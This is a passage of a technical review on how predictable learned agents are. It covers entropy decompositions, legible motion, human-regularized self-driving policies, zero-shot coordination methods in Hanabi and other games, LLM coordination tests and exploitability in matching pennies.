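A stranger in traffic often doesn't know which of several policies controls the car in front of her. Suppose a fraction wₖ of the cars use policy πₖ. The best she can do is to forecast the average of these policies, π̄ = Σ wₖπₖ. Her average surprise when she meets a car of type k is then H(πₖ) + KL(πₖ‖π̄). Averaging over all the types gives

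H(π̄) = Σ wₖ H(πₖ) + Σ wₖ KL(πₖ‖π̄)

The left side is the total entropy a stranger faces. The first sum is the average entropy of the individual policies. The second is the information the policy's identity gives about the action, or how much the stranger's surprise would fall, on average, if she knew which policy was driving.

If half the cars always yield and half always go, each car's policy has zero entropy. The stranger still faces 1 bit of uncertainty because she doesn't know which type of car she is watching, and a mark on the bonnet showing the type would remove it. If half the cars yield with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, she again faces 1 bit, but only 0.53 bits come from not knowing the type. The other 0.47 bits would remain even with the mark. An engineer who measures the entropy of each policy separately would miss the uncertainty about type in both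 cases. The Tartu cars with hidden reward weights create the same problem, since a bystander can't see which weights a car has.

Marvi and colleagues calculate epistemic uncertainty with the same identity, using networks in place of cars. For example, five networks might receive the same observation, with four yielding with probability 0.9 and the fifth with probability 0.1. The average policy then yields with probability 0.74, which has an entropy of 0.83 bits. The average entropy of the individual networks is 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.36 bits come from their disagreement.

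The identity term reflects real differences between cars in traffic, and a bystander can reduce her uncertainty by watching one car for a while. In an ensemble of networks, the term reflects limited training, so more experience should shrink it. The split can be wrong if the networks learned from the same data, because they may all make the same mistake and show no disagreement.

### Predictable and legible motion

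The observer may also not know the car's goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable from legible motion in robots that work near people. Motion is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it allows an observer to work out the goal. Predictability therefore depends on P(motion | goal) and legibility on P(goal | motion). The paper models both inferences by assuming that observers expect a robot to act efficiently, and its experiments supported the model's prediction that the two properties can conflict.

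A car approaching a junction can illustrate the conflict between predictability and legibility. Suppose an observer thinks the car is equally likely to turn left or go straight. She believes that 30% of drivers who are about to turn left first drift towards the left of their lane, and that 10% of drivers who are going straight do the same. If she already knows that the car will turn left, she expects it to stay centred, so her surprise is 0.51 bits if it does and 1.74 bits if it drifts. If she doesn't know, a drift raises her probability of a left turn from 50% to 75%, while staying centred lowers it to 44%. Drifting before a left turn is therefore less predictable than staying centred, but it makes the turn more legible.

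The mixture identity, with goals in place of policies, gives the size of the effect. If drivers behave as the observer believes, the car's position in its lane carries only 0.05 bits of information about the goal. If drivers who are about to turn left always drifted, and the observer knew it, the position would carry 0.76 bits. The average entropy of the position within each goal would also fall, from 0.68 bits to 0.23. So the conflict can fade once observers have learned a legible habit, because they then expect the drift.

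Exaggerating a movement makes its goal clearer only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, computed robot movements that make the goal as clear as possible within a bound on how surprising they could be. In tests with novice users, legibility rose significantly within the bound, but movements beyond it confused people and made them much less confident about what the robot intended. Bayes' rule with only two goals doesn't capture this confusion. A violent swerve to the left may be a hundred times more likely before a left turn than before going straight, which makes a left turn nearly certain under the two-goal model, but a real observer will also consider other explanations, such as the driver having fallen ill.

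In the journal version of this work, Dragan and Srinivasa write that generating legible motion online in complex situations remains a challenge. A busy junction is one such situation, where a movement has to be legible to several observers watching from different sides.

### Measuring prediction directly

One can also measure predictability by training a forecaster and counting its mistakes. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) did this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can get them permanently stuck. They trained four kinds of agent. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the puzzle. DRC has no such model but behaves as if it planned, and IMPALA doesn't plan.

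A policy with zero action entropy can still be hard to predict. Chung and colleagues trained a separate network to predict an agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. All the agents were greedy, so their action entropy was zero, and the puzzle in the main experiment was deterministic. Any wrong predictions there were therefore due to the network's errors rather than randomness. After 50,000 recorded steps, the network correctly predicted 40% of MuZero's sequences from the current state and action alone, or about 83% per action if the errors were independent.

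The forecaster's accuracy rose to 87% when it also received MuZero's current plan, the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most often in its search. MuZero could still depart from this plan, because it searches again at every step. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount. For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues gave the forecaster the network's internal activity instead, which helped only moderately.

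The forecaster also had to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. Access to the inner activity of DRC and IMPALA didn't improve these predictions, probably because the square had no effect on the reward, so the agents didn't need to represent it. This would matter on a road, where a bystander may care about an event that the car's training reward didn't cover.

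Another way to forecast an agent's behaviour is to run its policy in a learned model of the environment. For DRC and IMPALA, this worked even better than reading the planners' plans, as long as the model was accurate. Chung and colleagues then made accurate modelling harder by shrinking the model, replacing a quarter of the agent's moves with no move, or displaying the player up to one square from its true position. Action forecasts from simulation generally lost more accuracy than those from plans. They add that simulation may not suit real driving, where the model would have to predict camera images.

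People outside a car have neither its plan nor a copy of its policy, so they are most like the forecaster with 40% accuracy, except that they don't have 50,000 recorded steps to learn from. An indicator light shows them a small part of the plan. The experiments cover only one puzzle and four algorithms, so they are weak evidence of how much such information would improve predictions in traffic.

The same approach works when there is no policy to inspect. In *Do simulated agents move like people?*, LaRock, Zhang and Hackl (2026) compared 50,661 recorded journeys in the Paris region with 53,716 journeys from a traffic simulation on the same road network. They predicted each traveller's next junction from the junctions before it. Knowing more of the route improved predictions in both data sets, but the simulated travellers were more predictable overall. They also visited only 36% of the network's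 nodes, compared with 45% for the real travellers, and made fewer very long trips. A forecaster who learned only from such a simulation would probably be too confident about real travellers, even though many aggregate statistics are similar.

Researchers who study human drivers have an older measure of this kind, called steering entropy. A simple formula extrapolates the next steering wheel angle from the last few, and the prediction error is the difference between this forecast and the actual angle. Steering entropy is the Shannon entropy of the distribution of these errors across a set of bins. Attentive drivers steer smoothly, so their errors cluster near zero. Distracted drivers tend to let the car wander and then correct abruptly, which spreads the errors and raises the entropy.

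Steering entropy needs only a recording of the steering wheel's angle, so an analyst could compute it for a learned driver without access to the network's internals. But it measures how spread out the prediction errors are, not how surprised an observer is on average. If the prediction formula were always wrong by the same amount, every error would fall into one bin and the steering entropy would be zero. The formula also uses no information about the road, so a swerve around a pothole counts as unpredictable even if every passenger expected it.

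### Rewarding agents for being predictable to teammates

*Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a penalty for prediction error to the training of a team. In this method, called team regularisation or TeamReg, each agent's network has extra outputs that predict its teammates' actions from the agent's own observation. When actions are discrete, the penalty is the KL divergence between the predicted and actual action distributions.

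Two weights control how the team reduces this penalty. The weight λ₁ trains each agent to forecast its teammates better, which changes q, while λ₂ trains each agent to act as its teammates forecast, which changes π. If λ₂ is zero, the agents learn to forecast one another but aren't trained to be more predictable themselves. A positive λ₂ may lead an agent to give up an action that works well because its partner can't see the reason for it.

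Neither weight penalises entropy directly. Two agents that act randomly incur no KL penalty if each correctly predicts the other's action probabilities. An agent whose actions depend on something only it can see does incur a penalty, even if its own entropy is zero, because its teammate has to predict those actions from a different observation. The method therefore favours behaviour that depends on what both agents can see.

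*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024), a thesis that reprints the article, presents such auxiliary tasks as a way to find high-performing policies for cooperative teams. The tests include four small coordination games and a simulated football game. The observers in all of them are teammates from the same training run, and an observer from outside that run may have quite different expectations.

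### Training cars to drive like people

Road users mostly expect cars to drive as people do. An engineer can therefore take a model of human driving as a stand-in for the observer's forecast q and train the car to stay close to it. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* presents an algorithm of this kind, Human-Regularized PPO or HR-PPO. It starts with a reference policy τ, a network that imitates about 30 minutes of recorded human driving. The cars then train in self-play on a weighted combination of two aims, with weight 1 − λ on the usual PPO objective and weight λ on keeping this penalty small:

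KL(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) ln( τ(a)/π(a) )

The best version used λ = 0.06.

The reference policy, which imitates human drivers, had an average entropy of 0.10 nats on vehicles from the training recordings, equivalent to 1.1 equally likely actions out of 651. On vehicles it had not seen, the average was about 0.26 nats, or 1.3 actions. These figures do not describe the cars trained through self-play. Part of the gap probably reflects the network's unfamiliarity with the new recordings, since the human drivers in them are unlikely to be more random than those in the training set. Entropy can also vary widely over a short time. In one example, it ranged from 0.60 to 1.85 nats over six consecutive time steps.

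The reported average probability of the "sampled action" on the training vehicles, 0.69, is hard to reconcile with these entropies. If the reference policy had drawn those actions, an average entropy of 0.10 nats would imply an average probability of at least e^−0.10, or about 0.90. Either the actions did not come from that policy or one of the figures is inaccurate, so the entropies are best read as rough values.

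The tests used 10,000 new scenes. In one mode, the same policy drove every car. In the other, it drove one car while the rest repeated their recorded movements.

| Policy | Collisions among its own copies (%) | Collisions among recorded drivers (%) | Goals reached among recorded drivers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no human data | 8.94 | 27.30 | 67.40 |
| HR-PPO | 6.40 | 14.65 | 76.30 |
| Human reference policy | 14.11 | 14.40 | 43.95 |

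When driving among recorded human drivers, HR-PPO had about half as many collisions as PPO. It collided about as often as the reference policy but reached its goal far more often. Its paths were also closer to those of the human drivers, with an average displacement error of 0.54 on the training scenes compared with 1.32 for PPO. HR-PPO's advantage when driving among copies of itself is less certain. When the training was repeated with ten random seeds on a smaller set of 50 scenes, its collision rate among copies averaged 4.98%, compared with 3.33% for PPO.

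PPO's collision rate rose most steeply where a car's path crossed the paths of others. In those cases, 40% to 65% of PPO cars crashed among recorded drivers, while HR-PPO's rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points above its self-play rate. A review of 50 scenes suggested two reasons for HR-PPO's smaller increase. Its style matched that of the human drivers, which helped it anticipate them, and it kept more distance from other cars, which prevents crashes whether or not anyone can predict the car.

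The recorded drivers in these tests can't react, so nobody in the scene forecasts what the learned car will do. A low collision rate therefore shows that the car fits in with people, but not that people could anticipate it. The same paper suggests letting people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality, which would more directly test whether people can anticipate them.

The direction of the penalty matters here too, because KL divergence isn't symmetric. HR-PPO penalises KL(τ‖π), where τ is the human reference and π is the car's policy. This measures the error of someone who uses the car's policy to predict people. The error of someone who expects the car to behave like a person is KL(π‖τ). If the car yields with probability 0.95 where people yield with probability 0.2, KL(τ‖π) is 2.75 bits and KL(π‖τ) is 1.94 bits. If the car always yields where people yield 70% of the time, KL(τ‖π)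 is infinite and KL(π‖τ) is 0.51 bits. HR-PPO's penalty keeps a policy from giving zero probability to any action the reference might take, so the policy stays somewhat random wherever the reference is uncertain.

### Human-like variety or the most common choice

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) penalised the observer's error, KL(π‖τ), where π is a car's policy and τ is the reference, a large traffic model. The reference model's input covers the whole scene, while each policy's input covers only the car's surroundings. The paper also tested a likelihood reward, log τ(a), which is high when the reference model assigns a high probability to the car's action.

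The likelihood reward and the KL penalty favour different policies. The average of the likelihood reward is −H(π,τ), so maximising it minimises the observer's average surprise, including the part that comes from the policy's own entropy. If the reference yields 70% of the time, a policy that always yields gives the observer an average surprise of 0.51 bits, while one that also yields 70% of the time gives 0.88 bits. For a single decision, the likelihood reward therefore favours a greedy policy that always makes the most common human choice. The KL penalty leaves out the policy's entropy, so it favours a policy that varies its choices exactly as humans do.

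During training, the policy's entropy fell with the likelihood reward alone, but the KL penalty preserved it. Chang and colleagues scored realism by comparing 32 simulated versions of each scene with the recording. The likelihood reward slightly improved the score when cars always took their most probable action, but lowered it when they sampled from their five most probable actions. The KL penalty improved the score in both cases. A traffic simulator needs varied behavior, but a pedestrian facing a single car would be less surprised, on average, if the car always made the most common choice.

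On the realism benchmark, SPACeR scored 0.741, PPO 0.710 and a version of HR-PPO 0.716. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty's direction, because the HR-PPO version used a much smaller reference model that received only local observations. The quality of the reference seems to matter less than one might expect, since training with a small reference model that scored only 0.636 still produced a policy that scored 0.732. Chang and colleagues also warn that the benchmark rewards similarity to the recording, so a car can lose points for a valid manoeuvre that the recorded driver didn't choose.

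### How much human data is enough

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, revisited HR-PPO's penalty with a much faster simulator. They trained the self-play policies for 20 billion steps, up from 140 million, and the reference policies on 10 minutes to 30 hours of human driving. The table shows each reference policy's loss on new recordings and how the resulting self-play policy performed among recorded drivers.

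| Human driving used | Loss of the reference | At-fault collisions (%) | Off-road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 15.68 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 5.27 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 1.64 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 1.27 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The loss is a cross-entropy, the average surprisal of human drivers' actions under the reference's predictions. It equals the entropy of the drivers' actions plus the reference's forecast error. All the references were tested on the same held-out recordings, so the drivers' entropy is the same in every row, and the fall in loss from 15.68 to 1.27 comes entirely from lower forecast error. Most of the benefit came with little data. Between 30 minutes and 30 hours of data, the forecast error fell by 4.0, while the at-fault collision rates differed by no more than their reported uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.3 points. The policy doesn't seem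 to need a very accurate model of human drivers to fit in better with them.

The cars that trained without human data took 38 steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 64 for the cars with the penalty. They deviated from the human drivers by 13.3 metres along the direction of travel and 2.4 metres sideways, which means they followed roughly the right route but reached each point at the wrong time. The penalty reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. A pedestrian crossing through traffic has to predict this timing, and she can misjudge the gap if a car arrives earlier than she expects, even when its route is ordinary.

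The improvement came with more cars leaving the road. On 200 especially difficult scenes, at-fault collisions among recorded drivers rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% even with the penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues note that some of these crashes were nearly unavoidable, since a recorded car can cut into the lane regardless of the car beside it. A reference policy with very low entropy pulls the car towards one way of driving, and one with higher entropy leaves it more freedom, but they don't yet know which produces the better partner for people.

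## Low entropy and coordination with unfamiliar partners

When two cars meet in a street too narrow for both, one has to pull in and let the other through. Either car can do it, as long as both drivers expect the same one to. A rule such as "the car going downhill pulls in" is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if the partners share it. A car that always follows its convention has low action entropy and coordinates smoothly with cars that follow the same one. Its entropy is just as low when it meets a car with the opposite convention, but the two block each other.

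### Two conventions and a safe option

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
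| **Choose 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Choose 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The players each get 2 if they follow the same convention, either both choosing action 1 or both choosing action 2. If one chooses action 1 and the other chooses action 2, each gets −2. A player who chooses action 3 gets 1 whatever the partner does.

The self-play return is the average return agents earn with the partners they trained with, and the cross-play return is the average they earn with partners from a separate training run, which usually differs only in its random seed. Both conventions have a self-play return of 2. If half of all training runs settle on each convention, a randomly chosen pair of agents from different runs earns 2 half the time and −2 the other half, so the average cross-play return is 0. Agents that always choose action 3 earn 1 in both self-play and cross-play.

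An agent that always takes the same action has zero entropy, whether that action is 1, 2 or 3. Entropy therefore does not indicate which agents coordinate well with unfamiliar partners.

If both players swap the names of actions 1 and 2, the game's rules and payoffs stay the same, so the rules favour neither convention. Such a relabelling is called a symmetry, and a policy that stays the same under every symmetry of the game is symmetry-equivariant. Here, that means giving actions 1 and 2 the same probability. Always choosing action 3 meets this condition with zero entropy. Tossing a coin between actions 1 and 2 also meets it, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, but earns 0 on average.

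### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, made symmetry part of training. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without any practice together. Their method, Other-Play, looks for the policy that maximises

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where J is the average return, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a symmetry drawn at random. In the three-action game, the partner's actions 1 and 2 trade places half the time. Either convention then earns 0 on average, while action 3 still earns 1, so Other-Play chooses action 3.

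In a second example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine are interchangeable, so strangers who try for the full point match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Agents trained with Other-Play pick the tenth lever and score 0.9. Ordinary self-play gives agents no reason to pick it, because partners who train together can agree on a lever worth 1 point. Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers both use Other-Play, neither gains by switching to another learning rule, and no other stable pair of rules scores higher. The proof assumes that the actions have no labels, such as colours or numbers, that both designers could use to coordinate.

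The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give hints that tell a partner which cards have a given colour or rank, and they try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) points out that any permutation of the colours leaves the game unchanged, which gives 120 symmetries. Agents that train together easily develop private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card.

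Agents trained with SAD, a leading Hanabi algorithm at the time, averaged 23.97 in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and adding a training task, predicting whether each card was playable, raised it further to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed near 24 throughout, so the problem could not be detected from them.

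Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so an agent can score well in cross-play and still do poorly with people.

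Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn approximate symmetries, which also improved cross-play in Hanabi. Agents trained with Other-Play can still develop a private code if it doesn't depend on a symmetry. One such agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and permuting the colours doesn't break that code.

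### Why high entropy in training removes conventions

Forkel and colleagues found a method that needs no list of symmetries. They raise the entropy coefficient, the weight on the bonus for random action, far above its usual value. Their theorem applies to games in which all agents share one reward and each may see only part of the situation. The policy is a table with a separate set of probabilities for every history an agent can experience. Training follows the direction

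∇J(π) + α · E[ Σ γᵗ ∇H(π(·|τₜ)) ]

where α is the entropy coefficient, τₜ is the history up to step t, and γ is the discount on later steps. The theorem says that every such game has a finite threshold for α. Above it, training from any starting point ends at the same joint policy, and that policy respects every symmetry of the game. Agents from different runs are then interchangeable, so their cross-play return equals their self-play return.

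The proof starts from the case in which the objective contains only entropy. Training then has one fixed point, the uniformly random policy, and small deviations from it shrink. Adding back a small amount of reward, which is equivalent to making α large but finite, shifts the fixed point slightly. By the implicit function theorem, it remains the only fixed point in its neighbourhood.

A strong enough entropy term also rules out other resting points further away. Because rewards are bounded, it shrinks any large preference for one action, so every training run eventually enters the neighbourhood of the uniform policy and from then on only moves closer to the resting point there. Relabelling this resting point by a symmetry of the game must give another resting point, and since there is only one, the relabelling leaves it unchanged.

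In the three-action game, the earlier formula for the odds between two actions, with α as the coefficient, gives the policy at the end of training. With α = 1.2, the probabilities are about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. The policy's entropy is 1.07 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10, and its average return is only 0.69. The calculated threshold at which the first two actions become equally likely is α = 1.10, approximately. This agrees with the experiments of Forkel and colleagues, whose agents followed a convention at α = 1.0 but not at α = 1.2.

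A return of 0.69 is worse than always choosing action 3 would earn. Forkel and colleagues recover the difference by greedification, which means making the trained policy always take its most probable action. Here that is action 3, so the policy earns 1 with any partner and has zero entropy. Greedification works at a resting point because the most probable action also has the highest expected return given how everyone currently behaves. A slight preference, 0.44 against 0.28, is enough to identify that action.

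So far the theorem has been proven only for idealised training that follows the exact gradient continuously and uses a table instead of a neural network. An earlier version also covered training with finite steps and noisy estimates, which is how training works in practice, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof. They still conjecture that the theorem holds in that case.

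### Why the result depends on the form of the bonus

The training direction above makes the policy more random in the situations it visits, but does not reward steering towards situations that allow more randomness. The maximum-entropy objective, also common in reinforcement learning, does reward this because it adds all future entropy to the return, and the theorem does not hold for that objective.

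Forkel and colleagues show this by adding a round to the three-action game. If the players earn 2 in the first round, they move to a second, where each picks one of ten dummy actions that pay nothing. Picking at random produces ln 10 = 2.30 nats of entropy per player, or 4.61 in total. Players who follow a convention always reach the second round and produce all 4.61 nats. Players who choose uniformly in the first round produce 2 ln 3 = 2.20 nats there but reach the second with probability 2/9, so they produce 3.22 nats on average. The maximum-entropy objective therefore rewards agents for settling on a convention, and a larger α strengthens the incentive. Both conventions do equally well, so separate runs can end up with different ones however large α is. The entropy bonus in PPO estimates the form that the theorem covers.

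### Hanabi, Overcooked and Yōkai

Forkel and colleagues tested the idea with IPPO, in which each agent runs PPO on its own observations. These are their Hanabi results for one network design, with greedy agents throughout:

| Players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
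| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Every agent in the table has practically zero entropy when it plays, and for each number of players the self-play scores differ by less than a point. Yet with three players, one group scores 3.57 with unfamiliar partners and the other 24.28. The groups differed in entropy during training, but that difference is gone when the finished agents play. Someone with only the finished agents would have to pair them with unfamiliar partners to tell which group they came from.

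The two-player score of 24.45 also beat the previous best cross-play result, 24.30, from a variant of Off-Belief Learning. That method trains each agent as if its partner's past moves had come from a fixed reference policy, so that moves can't acquire a private meaning. On the same hardware, one two-player run of Forkel and colleagues' version took more than 240 hours, while an IPPO run took a little over 40.

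The individual scores are less certain than the pattern. Each comes from four or five training runs, and a second set of two-player runs with a coefficient of 0.01 averaged 22.78 in cross-play, compared with 15.45 for the first. Compatibility at a low coefficient seems to depend partly on chance, and a high coefficient doesn't guarantee it. When Forkel and colleagues made PPO rely slightly more on a learned estimate of future reward, with the coefficient at 0.05, cross-play fell from 24.48 to 16.18. They suspect that errors in the estimate can favour one convention over another. Networks without memory also needed much higher coefficients than networks with it.

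In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen, cross-play between greedy agents could keep improving as the entropy coefficient rose to 0.50. Earlier work on the game that Forkel and colleagues knew of had used at most 0.1, and sometimes only 0.005. At such high values, the agents did much worse when they sampled their actions than when they acted greedily.

Yōkai is a cooperative card game in which players take turns looking at hidden cards and must keep track of what the others know. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, turned it into a test for learned agents because cross-play scores in Hanabi had become nearly perfect. In Yōkai, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed only when the entropy coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

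### When a random partner is too unreliable

A smaller game helps to explain such failures. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or lose 3 points to show Bob the animal. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Either player can instead give up and gain 1 point. If both players take "on" to mean the same animal, they score 10, but if they use opposite conventions, they score −10. Strangers do best if Alice shows the animal, which leaves them with 7 points.

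Training with coefficients from 8.1 to 8.5 finds this plan. But if showing the animal costs 8 points, Alice learns to give up for 1 point, although showing it would still be worth 2 with a reliable partner. The high coefficient makes Bob unreliable. At 8.3, the formula for the odds implies that he guesses correctly only 70% of the time even when he can see the animal, so he earns about 6.6 points on average instead of 10. That justifies a cost of 3 but not 8. Greedification after training doesn't help, because Alice has already learned her preference with an unreliable partner.

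High entropy can also cause a policy to miss a safe option with a slightly lower reward. Suppose two players each score 3 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, 2 if both choose action 3, and 0 otherwise. Strangers should choose action 3 and score 2. But a nearly random partner chooses each action about equally often, which makes actions 1 and 2 look better. The greedy policy then splits its choices between those two actions and scores 1.5 on average. The ten-lever game has the same structure, so with a high enough entropy coefficient, training would favour the nine equal levers, whereas Other-Play picks the tenth.

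Randomness in the partner still helps during training. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), it exposes an agent to more situations and makes the partner's moves less informative. The agent then relies less on private codes and more on what the rules guarantee, for example that a hint of "blue" marks blue cards. Some methods add randomness to the partner directly. In E3T, as described in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the training partner mixes the agent's own policy with a random one. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), Kang, Lee and colleagues block off parts of the environment during training so that agents meet a wider range of imperfect partners, and they report good results with human partners.

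An agent can also adapt to its partner during play. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that a single policy trained to suit every partner may become too static, and proposes inferring the partner's intentions and adapting to them. Such an agent can have zero entropy given the history of the encounter and still behave differently with each partner, so its entropy would not show whether or how well it adapts.

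### Coordinating during the encounter

Removing private conventions sometimes leaves agents with nothing to coordinate on. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built a game in which two players must pick the same one of five cards. Ordinary IPPO agents matched every time with their training partners but only at chance, one time in five, with strangers. Other-Play agents matched at chance with everyone. High-entropy training did no better with strangers at any entropy coefficient, even 100,000.

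Benintendi and colleagues' own method, MATE, shows each agent where its partner's network is directing its attention and trains both to focus on the same object. Agents from different training runs picked the same card 82% of the time. Without the Other-Play component, agents always matched with their training partners but matched with unfamiliar partners only at chance level, so agents can still turn a shared view of attention into a private code. In a harder version of Overcooked, MATE scored 132 in cross-play and the best high-entropy setting scored 125, a difference within the uncertainty of the results.

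Large language models have the same problem without any training on the game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had them play a version of the cat and dog game in which showing the animal guarantees 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat", which worked when it played with itself. In one failed game, its partner GPT-5.2 read the light as "dog" and called that the natural convention. When each model was given the same situation 100 times, several turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so their action was almost perfectly predictable but gave Bob no information about the animal.

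Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe plan, so greater capability didn't reliably help. Giving every model a short set of written principles about coordination led them to take the guaranteed 5 points consistently.

### From games to roads

These games isolate a problem that also occurs on roads. Hu and colleagues mention the choice between driving on the left or the right, which is purely a convention, and cars from several firms that meet in new situations every day. Hayler and colleagues include a narrow tunnel that only one agent can pass at a time, and compare it with the trouble deployed Waymo cars have had breaking ties. They call success in such simple games necessary but not sufficient for real-world coordination.

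Driving differs from the games in ways that matter for the method. The theorem requires all players to share one score, as they do in Hanabi, but a driver in a hurry gains from going first at someone else's expense. Hanabi players also know exactly which game they are playing and know that their partners know it. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that such common knowledge is rare in complex real settings. Two drivers, for example, may disagree about whether a gap is wide enough for both.

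Roads already have conventions. A method that avoids arbitrary choices between left and right would not work in a country where everyone drives on the left, because a car there has to learn the local rule. Human-Regularized PPO and similar methods learn such rules from recordings of human driving. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained stand-ins for human Hanabi players in much the same way, using more than 100,000 two-player games from an online community with its own elaborate conventions. They report that current methods have significant difficulty working with these partners. They also warn that rigid conventions can be a safety risk where people can't adapt to them.

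Cross-play between training runs tests only whether agents from the same learning rule are compatible. To see whether that compatibility holds across implementations, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents for Yōkai with 11 variants of the software. Agents from different variants scored 4.85 together, and agents from the same variant scored 4.89, a difference well within the uncertainty. This is encouraging for firms that agree on a method and write their own code, though it covers one game and one method. It provides little evidence about how a car would coordinate with a rival firm's older model or a cyclist.

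The closest evidence from driving comes from PPO cars trained without human data, which collided about three times as often among recorded drivers as among copies of themselves. That comparison didn't vary the entropy coefficient. The coefficients used in Hanabi can't be carried over to driving either. A coefficient of 0.05 is 500 times the one Cornelisse and colleagues used for their cars, but the two tasks also have different rewards. Forkel and colleagues recommend trying a much wider range of coefficients than usual and measuring cross-play at each one. For cars, that would mean training several policies separately at each coefficient, then testing them together at the same junctions.

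## Predictability and exploitability in competitive games

In a competitive game, an opponent can exploit a player's predictability to win, whereas partners who share a goal both gain when they can predict each other. The clearest case is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Traffic conflicts are rarely zero-sum, because both drivers lose in a crash, but zero-sum games make it possible to calculate exactly how much a predictable player stands to lose.

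### Best responses in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ.

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given fixed strategy. If the matcher plays heads with probability 0.6, the other player's best response is to always play tails. This strategy wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, for an average gain of 0.2 a round. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin.

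The exploitability of a strategy is what a best-responding opponent earns against it, minus what that opponent would earn at equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, it is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the strategy belongs to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, both players earn 0 on average at equilibrium, so a player who chooses heads with probability p has an exploitability of |2p − 1|.

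| Probability of heads | Entropy (bits) | Loss per round to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.9997 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Lower entropy always means a larger loss in this game, but the two don't change in proportion. When the policy is close to a fair coin, a loss of x per round corresponds to an entropy only about 0.72x² bits below the maximum, so a policy can have almost the maximum entropy and still lose steadily.

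These losses are calculated for an opponent who already knows the strategy. An opponent who has to learn it from play needs roughly 10,000 rounds to distinguish a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one with reasonable confidence.

### Games where entropy misleads

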